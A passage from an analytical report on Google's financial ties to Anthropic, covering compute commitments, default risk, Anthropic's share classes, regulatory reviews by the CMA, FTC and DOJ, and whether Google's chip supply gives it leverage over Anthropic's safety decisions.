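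Customers clearly want Claude, but they may not pay enough to cover Anthropic's commitments into the 2030s. Anthropic lost money in the third quarter even at its current size, and low prices may explain some of the demand. The Crux AI deal is more circular in one respect, because Google part-owns the customer, has promised to guarantee some of its leases and counts a $16.8 billion contract with it in the backlog, as Rijo reports.

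### Who loses if Anthropic cannot pay

If Anthropic stopped paying for the AI XPV chips, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It would then cover any shortfall on the debt it guarantees, up to a reported $29 billion. Among the lenders, those without a guarantee would lose money first. Broadcom might also hold unpaid notes that Anthropic had issued in place of rent.

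Fluidstack would lose the income it needs to pay its own rent at the data centres, and if it defaulted, Google's guarantees would apply. Google could also lose payments for cloud services and much of the value of its shares in Anthropic. 信報 adds that Google may have to buy back chip systems from customers in certain circumstances.

Google expects to pay very little on its guarantees. 张 reports that Google valued them at $815 million in its accounts at the end of June, against a maximum of $43.8 billion. Even the $48.0 billion maximum in September was slightly more than Alphabet's operating income for one quarter, and the guarantees run for up to 15 years.

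The size of the loss would depend on why Anthropic failed. If Anthropic lost its customers to other AI companies, Google could use the empty data centres for Gemini or rent them to those companies. If demand for AI fell everywhere, Google would have to pay for data centres that few customers wanted, just as its other AI income shrank. Jonathan Petersen, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, calls a cut in spending by the big AI companies "the big macro risk", according to Channel Insider.

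### Other AI partnerships

Amazon has a similar relationship with Anthropic. According to Ojha, before the public offering Amazon had invested $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic had committed to spend up to $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. But Amazon depends less on its own Nova models than Google does on Gemini, so it loses less when a customer chooses Claude.

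Microsoft built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's progress improved Microsoft's products. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's stake was larger than Google's stake in Anthropic, and at first Microsoft had less of a competing model to protect.

Google may soon supply OpenAI as well. *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* (The Information, October 2026) cites one person familiar with the plan. The financial terms are unknown. OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead work on running its best models on TPUs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

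Under an official plan, Oracle will offer TPUs through its own cloud from 2027, becoming the first large cloud company besides Google to do so. The companies have not disclosed the capacity or prices, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

If the OpenAI deal goes ahead, Google will supply another leading rival without the insurance of a large stake in it, which would suggest that chip sales are reason enough to supply a rival. New buyers would also make Google less dependent on Anthropic. But they would compete with Anthropic and DeepMind for the same chips, and while those chips are scarce, Google gains less from selling them to Anthropic in particular.

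## Whether Google can influence Anthropic's direction and safety decisions

Google has almost no control over Anthropic, in the sense of a legal right to decide or block what the company does. It has some leverage, however, because it supplies chips that Anthropic would struggle to replace, and it could sway Anthropic's decisions by providing or withholding them.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate voting power from ownership:

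| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

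The Class F share lets the co-founders, led by chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, outvote all other shareholders combined. Without it, their stakes would give them only limited voting power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally chooses most of the board.

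If Google sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become voting Class A shares. Even a buyer who bought all of them could not outvote the founders.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This gives them a legal basis to give up revenue for safety, even if a large shareholder objects.

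In 2025 DatacenterDynamics reported, from court documents, that Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic and had no votes, board seats or board observers. Google can waive the 15% limit, so it is not much of a barrier, although Fortune (2026) still called it a hard cap in June. But more Class N shares would not give Google any votes. It still cannot elect a director with its shares, and no one has reported that it has gained a board seat by contract.

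### What regulators found

The most detailed public review is *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA asked whether Google had "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that allows it to review a deal as a merger. Material influence is the ability to affect how a company behaves in its market, including its strategic direction. It can come from votes, board seats, or supplying something the company depends on.

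The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seats, and none of the supply or funding agreements required its consent to Anthropic's decisions. Google did have a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, under a side letter first signed in October 2022. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests could differ from Google's. The CMA also reviewed many of the two companies' internal documents and found that most contact between them was about technical matters. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

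The CMA's decision is good evidence about Google's influence in 2024, because the CMA could read documents that outsiders can't. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because at the time of the decision Google had invested less than a tenth of the $33 billion it has now paid, and Anthropic had not yet signed its first very large TPU deal. The CMA also redacted some of Google's rights from the published decision, and it was studying commercial policy rather than safety.

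Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic, along with Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) warns that consultation rights could let a cloud company influence an AI developer, and that spending commitments could make it hard for the developer to leave. At least one cloud company received weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The staff concealed most of the names, so these findings may not concern Google. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

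In November 2024, after a court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, the US Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic said the proposal had "blindsided" it, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). Co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut ties, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*.

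The department dropped the demand in March 2025. The *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explains that a forced sale could have unintended consequences for AI. The department and the states suing alongside it still worried that Google's money could give it influence over AI developers, so they asked the court to make Google give notice before investing in them. Godoy (2025) reports in *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment* that Anthropic opposed the notice requirement too, arguing that it would discourage Google from investing in smaller AI companies.

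Anthropic's statements suggest that it considered Google hard to replace in early 2025, although it had a reason to exaggerate because it was defending an important source of money and chips.

### The argument for leverage

Google does not need votes to put pressure on Anthropic, because it could threaten to hold back chips. For this to change a decision, four things would have to be true:

1. Anthropic cannot quickly replace the compute it gets from Google.
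2. Google would gain by using this dependence.
3. The threat would be credible despite Google's contracts, the revenue it would lose and the risk of an antitrust case.
4. Anthropic's leaders would give in.

#### Could Anthropic replace Google's compute?

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD as well as on Google's TPUs, and Amazon has agreed to supply as much capacity as Google. Sean reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. But Google's contract is shorter than Amazon's, and Google accounts for an average of $16.5 billion of the roughly $34 billion a year that Anthropic must spend with the three companies.

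Moving to a different chip usually means rewriting software. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and the FTC's staff found signs that it was still moving them 17 months later. Anthropic has already done much of this rewriting, because it uses several kinds of chip.

Finding enough chips would be harder. Anthropic already uses its other capacity, new data centres take years to build, and other suppliers have shortages too. Anthropic could probably replace Google over several years, but not in a few months without limiting customers or research.

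Google would find it easier to withhold some of Anthropic's TPUs than others. Google runs the TPUs that Anthropic rents through its cloud, but Anthropic leases others from Broadcom and houses them elsewhere. Anthropic would still need Google's cooperation to get next-generation TPUs from either source.

Google could also stop selling Claude on its cloud platform, but this threat may be weakening. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and about 44% in the first nine months. That implies roughly 40% in the third quarter. Google accounts for only part of these sales, and its customers could buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon.

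#### Would Google gain?

If Anthropic delayed a new model for more safety tests, Google would gain as a competitor, because Gemini would compete with an older version of Claude for longer. Google would lose little as a supplier, since Anthropic owes its minimum payments either way. It might lose more as a shareholder. At the offering price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce the value of Google's stake by $14.7 billion.

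Google therefore has no consistent reason to want Anthropic to be less careful. It has clearer reasons to press for commercial concessions, such as higher prices, larger TPU orders or more sales of Claude through Google Cloud.

#### Would the threat be credible?

An open threat from Google to stop deliveries would be hard to believe. A serious breach could free Anthropic from its contract, and Google would then lose the rest of a $121.3 billion commitment. Google's shares in Anthropic would probably lose value too. Google would also be using its power over a rival after a court had found it to be an illegal monopolist in another market.

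The chip shortage means Google would lose somewhat less if it carried out a threat to cut off Anthropic's chip supply. In an internal document from the FTC's study, one cloud company noted that if its AI partner defaulted, it could resell the equipment built for that partner or use it itself. Google could easily do the same now, because other customers and DeepMind's researchers are waiting for chips.

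Google could more plausibly keep to its contracts but be less generous about whatever they don't cover. It might offer Anthropic less new capacity, deliver new chips later or charge more at renewal. Anthropic would struggle to tell this from an ordinary shortage.

Google's funding gives it less power over Anthropic than its chips do. Anthropic can draw at most another $10 billion from Google, partly on condition that it meets revenue targets. A long delay to a model could make Anthropic miss a target. But Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could do without the money.

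#### Would Anthropic give in?

Anthropic's leaders are well protected from shareholders. The founders cannot lose a general vote, and the trustees do not profit when the shares rise. In 2024 Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had worked at Google.

However, these protections do not secure Anthropic's supply of chips, so directors whose jobs are safe might still compromise to keep Claude running. Anthropic has refused to change its safety limits under pressure from the US government, but the government was not supplying most of its compute. Google does not supply most of it either, but losing Google's share would hurt Anthropic's whole business.

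The argument that Google has leverage over Anthropic is therefore strongest for small concessions on business terms. It is weak for safety decisions, because Google has little to gain from changing them and would harm its own interests by openly threatening Anthropic.

### Pressure without a threat

Anthropic's compute bills could affect its decisions even if Google never asked for anything. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that these costs are fixed, while Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

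Over their actual terms, Anthropic's commitments average about $49 billion a year, with $16.5 billion for Google Cloud and $32.2 billion for the Broadcom leases. Dividing both commitments by five gives about $55 billion a year, using the October figure for Google Cloud, but this overstates the annual cost because the Google Cloud contract lasts more than seven years. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and is growing quickly. At the third-quarter rate, it would be $68 billion a year, and the two commitments would equal about 72% of that.

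The payments will be uneven because rent on the Broadcom equipment starts as the machines arrive. Anthropic can also postpone some of that rent by paying with notes.

So far, revenue growth has made Anthropic's compute bills easier to pay. Zinner reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but 55% of it a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. The share rose to 58% in the third quarter, when compute costs grew by about 77% from the previous quarter while revenue grew by about 47%.

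#### The cost of a delay

Anthropic could afford to delay a model briefly. If the delay reduced one quarter's revenue by a tenth, or $1.7 billion, and costs stayed the same, its operating loss would rise from $567 million to about $2.3 billion. That is less than 2% of its cash and short-term investments.

A year without growth would be much more expensive, leaving Anthropic roughly $33 billion short. Commitments of $69.8 billion fall due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and other operating costs run at about $31 billion a year. Anthropic could cover the shortfall from its savings, but another $825.6 billion of commitments falls due later. Several years of slow growth would force it to raise money, renegotiate or default.

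Cancellation rights or prerequisites apply to $213.8 billion of these commitments, or about 24% of the $895.4 billion total. That probably includes much of the SpaceXAI deal. But a prerequisite releases Anthropic from a commitment only if it is not met. For example, Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, but if it decides to train a model more slowly, it cannot refuse capacity that has been delivered. Anthropic has no general right to cancel its Google Cloud minimum.

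If Anthropic stopped a training run, it could still use the chips to serve customers, as long as there was enough demand for its existing models. Pausing training is therefore cheaper than withholding a finished model that customers would pay for.

Anthropic is under pressure from all its suppliers to keep growing, whatever Google wants, and Google Cloud's minimum is only about 14% of the total. Google could influence specific decisions if Anthropic avoided those it expected Google to dislike. The CMA's guidelines recognise this kind of influence, but the CMA did not find it at Anthropic in 2024.

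### Has Google changed a safety decision?

There is no documented case of Google changing a safety decision at Anthropic. It could still have happened, because private conversations may have gone unnoticed and much of the contract text is secret. Two events in 2026 provide some further evidence.

#### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Anthropic refused to drop them. The Pentagon then gave Anthropic a supply-chain designation, a label for suppliers it considers a security risk. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors.

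Google increased its support for Anthropic as a supplier and investor that year, even though its sales to the Pentagon gave it a reason to distance itself from the company. It signed the cloud contract in March. In April the companies announced more TPU capacity and a $10 billion investment by Google. Anthropic called the TPU agreement its "most significant compute commitment to date".

Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, terms that Anthropic would not accept. This weakened Anthropic's bargaining position because the Pentagon had another leading model to use. Google had this effect as a competitor, and could have had it without supplying Anthropic or owning any of it.

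The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will accept serious consequences to keep a safety limit, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to Google, since there is no sign that Google asked it to give way.

#### The call for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at all frontier labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

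Anthropic could afford the proposed wait. Its minimum spending on Google Cloud averages about $4 billion over 90 days, but it could keep selling its existing models and use the chips for other work. Customers would have less reason to leave than if Anthropic slowed down alone, because the law would apply to its competitors too.

A longer pause would be harder for Anthropic to reconcile with its contracts. If the government blocked a training run for a year, Anthropic would still owe Google the minimum unless one of the contract's exceptions applied. Amodei's opposition to a general pause is therefore in Anthropic's financial interest, but that does not show the contracts caused it. He may oppose a pause because he thinks it would be ineffective or unsafe.

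Anthropic kept amending its Google Cloud contract in October, after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. The amendments are compatible with that call if he expects short delays between models and growing use of existing ones. They would conflict with it if safety required Anthropic to use much less compute for several years.

Google has not publicly opposed the slowdown on behalf of its chip business. DeepMind's chairman, Demis Hassabis, backed Amodei's September call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).
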